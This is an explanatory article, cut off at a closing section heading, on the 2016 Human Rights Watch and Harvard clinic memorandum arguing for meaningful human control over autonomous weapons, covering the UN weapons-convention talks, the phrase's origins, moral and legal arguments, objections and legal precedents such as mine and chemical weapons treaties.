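# "Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control": the 2016 Human Rights Watch and Harvard clinic memorandum

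## What was the memorandum, and why was it written in April 2016?

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) is a 16-page memorandum by Human Rights Watch, which investigates and campaigns against human rights abuses internationally, and the International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) at Harvard Law School, where students do supervised human rights work. The two organisations addressed it to diplomats about to meet at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that could choose and attack targets on their own. They argued that humans must keep meaningful control over each attack, that international law already uses the idea of control, and that states should ban weapons that operate without such control.

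Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked states to adopt a binding international treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", and national laws or policies to similar effect. They had made both requests in *Mind the Gap*, a report of April 2015, in wording that Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, quoted at the time. The 2015 report called for national "laws and policies", whereas a policy alone would satisfy the 2016 request. The grounds for the ban had also changed. *Mind the Gap* based it on the difficulty of holding anyone liable for what such a weapon does, while the memorandum put human control first and treated liability as one of several things that control would secure.

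### What the ban would cover

The memorandum defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control ("engage" is the military word for attack). Selection and engagement are the weapon's "critical functions", a term the organisations took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict. According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the ICRC's own list was longer and covered acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A machine that finds and follows an aircraft, then waits for an officer to decide whether to fire, performs critical functions by itself under the ICRC's list but arguably performs none under the memorandum's.

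If the weapons are defined by the control they lack, banning them is nearly the same as requiring control. Human Rights Watch (2016) accepted this in its press release for the launch, saying that requiring control would in effect prohibit the weapons. The reach of the ban therefore depends on how much control counts as meaningful.

*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by Article 36, the small British organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", gives the example of a soldier who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) describes autonomous weapons as attacking "without human intervention", and Human Rights Watch's own press release describes fully autonomous weapons the same way. That wording might not cover the soldier's weapon, because a person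 intervenes by pressing the button. The memorandum's definition does cover it, because few people would call the soldier's control meaningful.

The two organisations also treated "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), the term used in the Geneva talks, as another name for the weapons they wanted to ban. Governments had not agreed on that definition or any other.

### The treaty and its meetings

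The memorandum's readers represented the parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention's prohibitions and restrictions are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that have joined it. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols: non-detectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Campaigners cared most about the laser protocol because the parties had used it in 1995 to ban a weapon that was still in development, and the campaigners wanted them to do so again.

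The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so one objector can block a new protocol. In *Report on Activities*, a detailed account of the April 2016 meeting, Wareham (2016), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recalls two earlier disappointments. In 1996 the parties agreed on only a weak text on landmines, and Canada took the subject outside the CCW, where other states joined it in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Ten years later the parties failed to agree on cluster munitions. Norway likewise took the subject outside the CCW, and a separate convention followed in 2008. The campaign, which Human Rights Watch had co-founded and coordinated, therefore hoped for a CCW protocol but kept open the option of seeking a treaty elsewhere.

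The parties began cautiously on autonomous weapons, with informal meetings of experts in May 2014 and April 2015. Participants could exchange views and hear specialists, and the chair could write a summary, but the meetings produced no decisions. In November 2015 the parties agreed to hold a third meeting on 11 to 15 April 2016. This time the experts could also agree by consensus on recommendations for the Fifth Review Conference that December, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2016). Review conferences are held every five years and can set up new bodies and negotiations. The April 2016 meeting was therefore the first of these talks that could produce an agreed text for a conference with power to act on it. That is probably the best explanation of why the two organisations put their case for control to delegates then.

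### Where the phrase came from

People had spoken of "human control" over weapons for years. UNIDIR found the term in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive and in early statements by a group of scientists and scholars opposed to armed robots. Both UNIDIR and Article 36 say that Article 36 coined the longer phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It grew out of a dispute with the British government.

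In March 2013, a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal provided the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war. Both statements could be true if "human control" meant very little, since a person always sets some parameters of a mission, even for the most independent machine imaginable. The phrase therefore needed two additions. "Meaningful" rules out control that exists only on paper, and "over individual attacks" prevents a commander from approving a whole campaign once and leaving the rest to the machine.

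That November, Article 36 circulated its briefing to CCW delegates and, in a statement to their meeting, urged states to concentrate on defining the phrase (Article 36, 2013). Human Rights Watch (2013) was already using the phrase at the same meeting, but it spoke of control over "targeting and kill decisions". The next year, UNIDIR noticed that people were repeating "meaningful human control" but dropping or replacing the part about what the control was over. In 2016 Human Rights Watch and the clinic restored that part, writing that humans should control individual attacks and not simply overall operations. They quoted Article 36 on what control involves but did not mention that it had invented the term.

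The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to governments that had no intention of backing a ban. Hardly any state would argue for releasing weapons under no human control, as Article 36 observed in 2013, so nearly all could accept the principle and argue about the word "meaningful". Article 36 (2016) acknowledged in a background paper for the April meeting that the word was there to show that the necessary control needed further definition, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have raised the same question. The organisation thought parties with different expectations of what autonomous weapons might do for them would find this starting point easier to accept. UNIDIR saw practical merits too, since people without technical training can understand the idea and nobody has to predict how robotics will develop.

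UNIDIR also saw that the agreement might be superficial. Some people take human control to mean that a person decides on each target. Others think that good design and reliable, predictable behaviour provide enough control, with nobody "in the loop" at the moment of attack. Both groups can endorse the phrase. At the April 2016 meeting, for example, the Netherlands said that it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but that it could not support a moratorium on them either.

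Article 36 itself wanted a treaty ban, so the phrase "meaningful human control" was never used only by neutral parties. But a government that accepted the phrase committed itself to very little. Human Rights Watch and the clinic tried to make acceptance entail a ban, arguing that only a prohibition on using fully autonomous weapons could guarantee control over individual attacks. This is the step in their argument that a government like the Dutch one would reject.

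### The authors and their earlier reports

The memorandum carries the names of the two organisations but no individual's. Human Rights Watch's press release calls Bonnie Docherty the memorandum's lead author. She was a senior researcher in the arms division of Human Rights Watch and a lecturer at the Harvard clinic. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record*, which lists the two organisations' joint publications up to 2018, names her as principal author of all of them. Two of her students, Lan Mei and Kristen Zornada, attended the April meeting with the Human Rights Watch delegation, and Wareham credits them and Docherty for notes of the debates. Neither Wareham nor the memorandum credits a student with writing it.

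The series began in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on weapons that would lack the human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians. Many experts then expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, and some sooner, according to Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*. The 2016 memorandum says "years, not decades", citing an open letter that AI and robotics researchers had signed the previous summer. Human Rights Watch and IHRC had written another 16-page memorandum to CCW delegates in 2013, *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, on why the existing law of armed conflict would not be enough.

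*Mind the Gap* followed in April 2015 with 38 pages on liability, and a shorter study that November covered the history of the blinding laser ban. *Making the Case* came out after the memorandum, in December 2016, and answers 16 arguments against a ban over 49 pages. All six reports on the list from November 2013 to December 2016 were published in months when the CCW was meeting in Geneva. The memorandum is best read as part of a long lobbying effort, focused on the idea that delegates already found most agreeable.

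### The April meeting and what came of it

Delegations from 94 states, 82 of them parties to the convention, attended the meeting, which Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired. Thirty-four invited experts spoke. Two participants wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that four issues from the first meeting, two years before, still summed up the debate: definitions, human control, accountability and the legal review of new weapons.

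Definitions caused the most trouble. More than a dozen states affirmed that LAWS did not yet exist, but they had different machines in mind. The British delegation described a system that could understand a commander's broader intent and decide for itself how to bring about the desired result, and wanted to exclude existing highly automated weapons from the discussion. The memorandum's definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without adequate control, including weapons far less capable than the system Britain described. Britain concluded that it was too soon to ban something "we cannot define". Egypt, by contrast, asked what the difficulty was in banning the weapons now if everyone agreed that they did not exist.

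Switzerland proposed drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable systems later. Its working definition covered any weapon that could partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by the law of armed conflict. Richard Moyes of Article 36 defined the weapons as those with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control, which was the definition closest to the memorandum's. Poland also preferred to define them by the absence of meaningful human control.

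The United States repeated its preference for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, acknowledged that the campaigners' phrase had gained support but said it did not resolve the technological, legal and moral requirements. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua joined the call for a ban during the week, bringing the total to 14 states.

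Biontino took the recommendations, the only text that governments agreed that week, through four drafts. In the first of three off-the-record consultations, the campaign's coordinator asked for clear language on human control. The version that delegates accepted on the Friday evening referred to the critical importance of views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" and did not include the memorandum's central term, "meaningful human control". Biontino presented the wording as a rapprochement between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. Wareham called it awkward and the text as a whole unambitious.

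There is also little sign that the memorandum influenced anyone. Wareham lists it first among the campaign's contributions, which also include several papers from Article 36, but she mentions no delegation citing it in her state-by-state account. Delegates referred to meaningful human control throughout the meeting, but they had also done so at the two previous meetings, before the memorandum existed.

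The recommendation with practical consequences was that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that any interested state could join. The group would look for a working definition and agree on possible "recommendations on options". Campaigners wanted more than options, but they valued the change to a formal body. Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) pointed out that earlier groups of this type had led to negotiations on new protocols.

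Biontino presented his report to the preparatory committee on 1 September. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, a bulletin by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group within the campaign, recorded widespread support there for the GGE. The Review Conference set up the group in December. In April, many states had favoured about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, nineteen months after the memorandum. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports that the group affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy.

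## What did the memorandum say human control requires, and why?

Human Rights Watch and IHRC asked for human control over the selection and engagement of targets. They took this to cover when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and what effects it has, a sentence they borrowed from Article 36. The control has to extend to each individual attack, as in Article 36's original phrase.

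The memorandum mentions two further abilities outside its definition. In a passage on commanders' liability, the organisations wrote that control gives people the potential to intervene if someone hacks a weapon or it malfunctions. They also thought "control" was more likely than the American term "appropriate human judgment" to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. They did not say whether a weapon that lacked these abilities would fail the test. Gunners cannot call back an artillery shell after firing it, yet few people would say they lack control over it.

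### The moral argument

The memorandum's moral argument is that only people are fit to decide to kill. They have "prudential judgment", which the organisations, following a statement by the Holy See, explained as the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. This takes more than numerical analysis of past attacks, so a machine would struggle with it however much data it had. People also feel the weight of taking a life, and they can empathise with the person they are about to shoot. Empathy can hold them back, but only if they choose whom to target and when to fire.

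The organisations also argued that letting a machine decide who dies undermines human dignity. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or what its loss means, so giving it that decision denies victims, including soldiers, the respect that every human being deserves.

The claims about judgment and empathy are partly predictions about how machines and soldiers behave, so evidence could count against them. Critics pointed out that soldiers also kill out of fear and anger. In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic granted that this objection had some merit. They replied that most people strongly resist killing, and that a leader would not have to worry about machines refusing to fire on the country's own people, as troops might.

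The dignity argument would hold even if machines behaved better than soldiers, but it applies only where the machine has made the decision. Few people object to a guided missile on the ground that it does not understand the value of life, because a person chose the target. People disagree about when a machine has made the decision.

Human control may not be enough to protect dignity. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Docherty and her Harvard students suggested that a treaty could ban weapons that select human beings as targets, even under meaningful human control, because such weapons represent people by data like weight, heat or sound. The 2016 memorandum does not suggest such a ban.

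### The legal argument

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that applying both rules requires human abilities. A soldier tells whether someone is surrendering from tone of voice and body language, which the soldier can read by identifying with another human being. A commander weighing harm against advantage has to judge the particular case as a reasonable commander would. *Making the Case* added that the balance can change between a weapon's launch and its strike, so an attack that the commander correctly judged acceptable at launch may cause excessive civilian harm when the weapon strikes.

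This argument depends on what machines cannot do, and it weakens as they improve. Article 36's background paper for the April meeting made a stronger argument, that the law of armed conflict addresses people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including verifying the target and cancelling the attack if circumstances require it. A machine that follows its program is not applying the law, however well it performs. A commander has to judge whether the process it carries out is lawful. Docherty later used similar reasoning in the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the treaty elements (2020), writing that even if machines could replicate human judgment, the law is for humans to implement.

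The organisations also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from a Hague convention of 1899 and appears in Additional Protocol I. The clause protects civilians and combatants through custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The organisations held that the clause applies because no existing law specifically covers weapons without meaningful human control. The ICRC understands humanity to require compassion and an ability to protect. Machines feel no compassion and would have trouble obeying the rules that protect civilians, so people must stay in control if humanity is to play any part in choosing targets.

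Critics answer that the clause applies only where the law has gaps, and that such gaps are rare. The organisations replied in *Making the Case* that existing law covers these weapons only in general terms, and that the clause should at least guide the interpretation of unclear rules. The second claim is easier to accept, but it does not by itself produce a ban.

They also cited opinion polls as evidence of public conscience, a phrase the memorandum had quoted but did not discuss further. In a 2015 survey, 56 percent of respondents opposed developing and using the weapons. But the survey reached 1,002 people from 54 countries, fewer than 19 per country on average, so it is weak evidence of public conscience worldwide.

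Human rights law, which also governs policing, forbids arbitrary killing. Police may use lethal force only to protect life, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The organisations doubted that a machine could judge any of these conditions in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the African Charter, supported their position in November 2015, when it wrote that machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control".

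### The accountability gap

A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but the organisations argued that it would probably have nobody to convict if a fully autonomous weapon did something equivalent. They gave their reasons at length in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) and summarised them in the memorandum.

The machine cannot be guilty of a crime, because a crime requires a mental state as well as an act. Punishment would also neither hurt nor deter it. Because the machine chose the target, the operator or commander who sent it out did not order the unlawful attack, and neither is directly liable unless they meant to commit a crime with it. Command responsibility, the rule that superiors answer for crimes by subordinates whom they failed to stop or punish, fits badly because, strictly speaking, a machine without intentions commits no crime for a superior to answer for.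 The commander may also have had no reason to expect the attack, or no time to stop it, and cannot punish a machine afterwards.

Human Rights Watch applied similar reasoning to programmers and manufacturers, who may not intend or foresee the particular attack. Suing for compensation would also be hard. In the United States, the military is immune from lawsuits over wartime combat and acts abroad, and its contractors have similar protection if they built the weapon to government specifications.

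If meaningful human control were required, a person would choose when the weapon fires and could be directly liable. The commander would know how decisions to fire are made and could prevent unlawful ones, so command responsibility could apply. A commander who used a weapon without such control could also be prosecuted, even if its use was otherwise lawful.

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American legal scholar Crootof quoted the memorandum on this point and disagreed. A well-informed, well-trained operator might deploy a tested and largely predictable weapon that still does something that seriously violates the law. It would be clear who was in control, but international criminal law could convict no one because nobody acted wilfully. Crootof would rather make states pay for such harm under a new system of "war torts".

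Crootof seems right that the organisations promised too much. They could reply, as they wrote in *Making the Case*, that control over an unpredictable weapon is not meaningful. But every weapon sometimes has effects its users did not expect, and an honest mistake with an ordinary bomb may also leave nobody to punish. Control does make it easier to identify the guilty person when there is one. The separate offence of using an uncontrolled weapon would escape the objection, because it does not depend on what the weapon did, but a court could apply it only if the law defined meaningful control.

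### How much control is enough?

The organisations never said what makes human control meaningful, and until somebody does, their definition of fully autonomous weapons as those without meaningful control is circular. They acknowledged part of the problem, writing that states would have to agree on "a clear and shared definition" to make the standard useful. Crootof illustrates how widely the definitions could differ. One government might want a person to approve each action, another might accept a person with a veto, and a third might regard the original programming as enough control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), called the requirement "little more than an empty box".

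The three arguments also do not support a single threshold of human control. A commander's agreement in advance to take the blame for whatever a weapon did would provide some accountability, but it would not protect a surrendering soldier if no human was watching.

Article 36 offered delegates more detail in April 2016. Its background paper lists four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand;
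- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

The paper also gives a rule of thumb that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land. But each element needs a test of how much is enough, and Article 36 did not set those tests.

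Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), covered the same elements for the same meeting and extended them to the design of a weapon before a war and to liability afterwards. They were more flexible about intervention than Human Rights Watch and the clinic. For systems faster than any person, they accepted that another system or process might intervene, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. But they held that a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgment about each. The law does not settle where one attack ends and another begins, since a single attack can involve several strikes on several objects. Roff and Moyes expected governments to draw such lines by political choice.

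The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' 2019 treaty paper filled in much of what the memorandum had left out. It divided control into three kinds of components. The decision-making components are an operator's understanding of the surroundings and of the weapon, and enough time to deliberate. The technological components are predictability and reliability, the weapon's ability to send information back, and a person's ability to intervene after switching it on. The operational components limit where and for how long the weapon operates, what it may target, and how much time may pass between the legal assessment and the strike. No component is sufficient alone. The paper treats accountability, which Article 36 had counted as an element of control, only as a reason for wanting control.

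The proposed treaty would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, and would require meaningful human control over each one. This avoids the circular definition because an inspector can establish how a weapon finds its targets before considering whether it is under human control. The two organisations later described the weapons in the same way in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025).

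### An illustration: a munition that hunts radars

Some loitering munitions are armed drones that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy NG can search for up to nine hours. Suppose, as an illustration, that an officer sends such a weapon to search 400 square kilometres for that long, with no radio link back.

The technology does fairly well on Article 36's list, because the officer can understand that the sensor responds to certain radar signals. The problem is information, because the officer knew the area at launch, but by the eighth hour the enemy may have parked a mobile radar beside a hospital, and the munition detects the radar without recognising the hospital. The officer's judgement is then eight hours old, and nobody can intervene. Accountability is complicated, because the officer ordered the launch but did not choose that radar.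 Article 36 would also ask whether a radar the officer did not know about can be the "specific military objective" that a lawful attack needs.

The decision-making and technological components on the campaign's list give much the same result. The officer can use the operational components to see what to change. If the search lasts twenty minutes over a few square kilometres of empty desert, the officer's knowledge should still be accurate when the munition strikes. A link that shows the target and allows the officer to abort would also help. Most supporters of the requirement would probably accept the short desert flight with a link and reject a nine-hour flight over a town without one. Neither list settles the cases in between, such as a two-hour flight over farmland with a link that the enemy sometimes jams.

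### Objections

Ronald Bailey (2016) answered the memorandum in *Killer Robots: Protectors of Human Rights?*, an article for the American magazine *Reason*, and called a ban premature. He relied mainly on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that a machine need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is a civilian. Arkin adds that it could have better sensors than a soldier and would feel no fear or fatigue. On accountability, Bailey cited the law professor Peter Margulies, who would hold commanders responsible for what their machines do and put the machines under a dedicated command whose officers understand the weapons' limits.

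*Making the Case* answered arguments of this kind by saying that nobody should assume such machines are coming, and that armies would not confine them to the situations they handle well. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe strikes on lone targets in empty deserts, but armies used the weapons in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. That is a fair warning about how armies behave, but it does not refute Arkin, who claims only that the technology may save civilians "if done correctly". Bailey summarised the dignity argument but did not reply to it directly. Margulies also wanted machines to be able to refer ambiguous cases to their commanders for review, which is a form of human control.

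Others think the requirement is unnecessary because control already exists. According to a guest post on the ICRC's blog, which followed a March 2018 roundtable and does not represent ICRC policy, a weapon's behaviour carries out an earlier human decision because people write its software. On this view, control means any measures that ensure an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not a person is watching. If dignity demands more, the post argues, states should require human involvement separately and not call it control.

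*Making the Case* also replies to this position, arguing that control at the design stage leaves too much unpredictable because large programs interact in ways that nobody has tested and some weapons may learn. This reply works against complex weapons but hardly applies to the radar-hunting munition, whose program is simple. Article 36's point about context answers the position better, since even a perfectly predictable program can still run in a situation that its user did not expect.

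Some governments have complained that "meaningful human control" is too vague for a legal rule. Docherty replied that law often uses such standards, including the "effective command and control" that makes a commander liable, and that their meaning becomes clearer over time. Crootof sees an advantage in vagueness, because states can agree on a principle first and argue about the details later. The comparison with commanders is imperfect because a court can work out what control meant in a past case, whereas a government needs to know whether a treaty allows a weapon before paying to build it.

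A precise definition of control may be too strict. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scholars, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Crootof objected that many existing weapons would fail this test, including precision-guided munitions that can spare both civilians and aircrew. She would reject any definition that increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. Docherty partly answered this concern by accepting that missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful control, since they work within tight limits, fire at munitions and allow a human override. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises the broader difficulty that it seems paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy. Campaigners are unlikely to see this as an objection, because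 they want autonomy to be restricted.

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed that the level of human control required should depend on the weapon and its use. They distinguished five levels, from a person who selects the target and starts the attack to a program that does both alone. Normally a person would have to choose the target, though a program could suggest candidates. States could agree on exceptions according to what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Iron Dome might need only a supervisor with a veto, while a robot sentry on the Korean border would need a person's approval before each attack. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count in favour of stricter control, so the officer in the illustration would ordinarily have to pick the radar. A government that wanted more autonomy for a weapon would have to persuade other governments to allow it. Amoroso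 and Tamburrini doubted that the CCW would take up a treaty on human control soon, because the United States and other military powers opposed one.

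## Do the legal precedents support a duty of human control?

The second half of the memorandum collects places where international law already deals with control: the treaties on mines and on biological and chemical weapons, the rules on when a state or a commander is responsible for other people's acts, and environmental law. Human Rights Watch and IHRC were trying to meet an objection that governments that disliked the requirement could raise, that it was new as well as vague.

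Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that control is a familiar legal idea that "could be adapted to the arms context" in a new treaty. They acknowledge that no arms treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control". They do not go further and claim that existing law already imposes a general duty of human control, which would oblige armies to keep control over each attack.

The modest conclusion is easy to defend because one or two good examples are enough to support it. It is less clear how much the examples support a rule about individual attacks, and the organisations mostly did not discuss what each body of law still permits.

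### Sea mines

The oldest precedent is Hague Convention VIII of 1907. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports damaged both fleets and merchant ships, during the war and after it. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts, the dominant naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines, while emerging naval powers wanted to keep mines for blockades and for hampering pursuers. The convention, a compromise, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

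Human Rights Watch and IHRC infer that such mines become unacceptably dangerous without human control. The wording partly supports this, but a drifting contact mine explodes against any ship that touches it, including a ship the crew that laid it did not choose. The convention allows this for up to an hour. According to Chatham House, the hour gave a warship time to escape its pursuer, after which the cut-off protected innocent shipping. The rule therefore limits how long an uncontrolled weapon may stay dangerous, which makes it a decent precedent for the time limits in the campaign's 2019 treaty paper but a poor one for control over each attack.

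The organisations also leave out anchored mines. The convention's text, published by the U.S. State Department, allows these if they become harmless on breaking loose from their moorings. They too explode on contact, without anyone deciding that they should. War on the Rocks, an American defence website, explains that "automatic" mines are those outside the miner's direct control, whether anchored or not. The convention's preamble describes forbidding automatic mines as "impossible". If anchored mines "cease to be under surveillance", the state that laid them must warn shipowners as soon as military needs permit, but it does not have to resume watching the mines.

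Newer mines resemble fully autonomous weapons more closely. Some lie on the seabed and react to a ship's magnetic, acoustic or pressure signature, and others release a weapon when a target meets programmed criteria. The 1907 convention covers only contact mines, so it doesn't apply to these, although the general law of armed conflict does. The Chatham House summary adds that mines capable of discrimination need not become harmless if they break loose, because their users should program them to attack only legitimate targets. On that reasoning, a machine that selects targets well needs fewer restrictions, which is nearly the opposite of what the organisations wanted to show.

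### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a better precedent, and it isolates the human decision more clearly than anything else in the memorandum. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control does not meet that definition. The treaty's parties may not use a Claymore, a mine that throws fragments in one direction, with a tripwire, but they may use it if a soldier watches the ground and fires it. The weapon is the same in both cases, so the legal difference is whether a person decides to detonate it. Canada explained in 2002 that with command-detonated mines a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

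However, the treaty does not apply that distinction to every mine. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* quotes the rest of the definition, which excludes mines that vehicles set off, even if they carry anti-handling devices (which detonate a mine when somebody disturbs it). An anti-vehicle mine can explode under a bus as easily as under an army truck, and no person chooses between them. If the parties had objected to the lack of human control itself, they would have had the same reason to ban these mines. They seem to have cared more about the harm that one type of weapon had done. In the preamble, which Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) quotes, they write of ending "the suffering and casualties caused by anti-personnel mines".

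The distinction between people and vehicles might help campaigners more in arguing for a different rule. A ban on devices that a human body triggers, with the anti-vehicle version left legal, looks more like the 2019 proposal to ban weapons that select human beings as targets than like a rule requiring control over every attack, whatever the target.

A defender of autonomous weapons could also accept the whole treaty and argue that its parties banned mines because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. The organisations call mines "uncontrollable and thus indiscriminate". That inference holds for mines, but someone would have to show that it also holds for a machine with cameras and software.

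The Mine Ban Treaty has lost members since the memorandum came out. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine clearance charity MAG, which expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The treaty's president later counted all five as having left. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason, and that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to make new mines. Ukraine, which could not withdraw during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in the same period, and the treaty now has 162 member countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

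None of this changes the distinction the treaty draws. But the organisations also used the treaty as evidence that states object to weapons that kill without human control. That evidence is weaker if governments drop the objection when a dangerous neighbour goes to war. The United States never joined the treaty. Abramson describes a December 2025 directive that lets American commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a while. This resembles the 1907 compromise, in which a time limit made up for the lack of human control.

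### Biological and chemical weapons

In a 1969 report, the UN secretary-general called controllability "a most important consideration" in using chemical and biological agents as weapons. Once an attacker releases them into the air, the attacker can control them only as long as the weather is predictable. Migrating animals can carry biological agents further, and chemicals can spread through underground water. That December, the General Assembly declared in Resolution 2603 that using either kind of weapon was contrary to general principles of international law, partly because the effects are "often uncontrollable and unpredictable" and may injure combatants and non-combatants alike.

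The UN General Assembly adopted *Question of chemical and bacteriological (biological) weapons* (1969) by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions and 7 members not voting. Human Rights Watch and IHRC stress that only three states voted against it and give the full count in a footnote. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one was a statement about existing law, made before the conventions of 1972 and 1993 banned the weapons. It therefore comes closest of all the precedents to supporting the strong conclusion.

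The chemical weapons precedent concerns a different kind of control, though. An officer who orders a gas attack chooses the place, the time and the enemy unit, as the organisations concede, but loses control afterwards, when the wind moves the gas. With a fully autonomous weapon, the user may lose control earlier. An autonomous drone with a small warhead may harm nothing beyond a few metres, so its effects are well under control, but nobody has chosen the person it hits. In both cases, the user may not know who the victims will be. The analogy is therefore good for an autonomous weapon that behaves unpredictably, but weak for one that reliably attacks a narrow class of military objects.

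Lawyers who review new weapons can accept the 1969 reasoning and still approve an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, lists three tests for such reviews. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature, it must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to control its harmful effects. The article argues that programmers can control these effects by restricting the system to suitable munitions. This restriction limits the size of the explosion but does not address who picked the target.

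### States and the groups they support

The phrase "effective control" comes from another area of law, which determines when a state is responsible for the acts of people who are not its officials. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua argued that the acts of the contra rebels were legally American acts because the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, chosen their targets and planned their operations. The International Court of Justice held that the American involvement was itself an unlawful interference, but that the contras' own violations were not attributable to the United States. Attribution would have required the United States to have "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the violations happened. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the court added that a claimant must show such control, or instructions from the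 state, "in respect of each operation", not just over the group's actions in general.

The organisations saw a parallel between the court's test and their own demand for control over individual attacks. The two are similar in that the court rejected general influence as insufficient. But the court's test applied to an operation, which may include many attacks, and the memorandum itself distinguishes control over individual attacks from control over "overall operations".

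The bigger problem is that the effective control test hardly ever applies to an army's own weapons. A state is responsible for its armed forces because they are its organs, whether or not the central government controlled a given operation. The memorandum acknowledges this general rule in a footnote. If soldiers launch an autonomous weapon and it unlawfully destroys a clinic, their government cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that it lacked effective control of the machine. The accountability gap that the organisations warn of here fits individual criminal liability, which they discuss elsewhere, much better than it fits state responsibility.

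The test also creates no duty to exercise control. The court did not tell the United States to supervise the contras more closely. It declined to attribute their crimes to the United States because US control over them was too loose. Under a similar rule for weapons, a government would benefit from knowing and deciding less, so a treaty would have to make the absence of control the violation.

In a footnote, the organisations also cite the law of occupation, which requires an army with effective control of a territory to protect the people living there. They suggest that operators in control of a weapon could have similar duties. Here too, the duties arise from control that someone already has.

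### Commanders and machines

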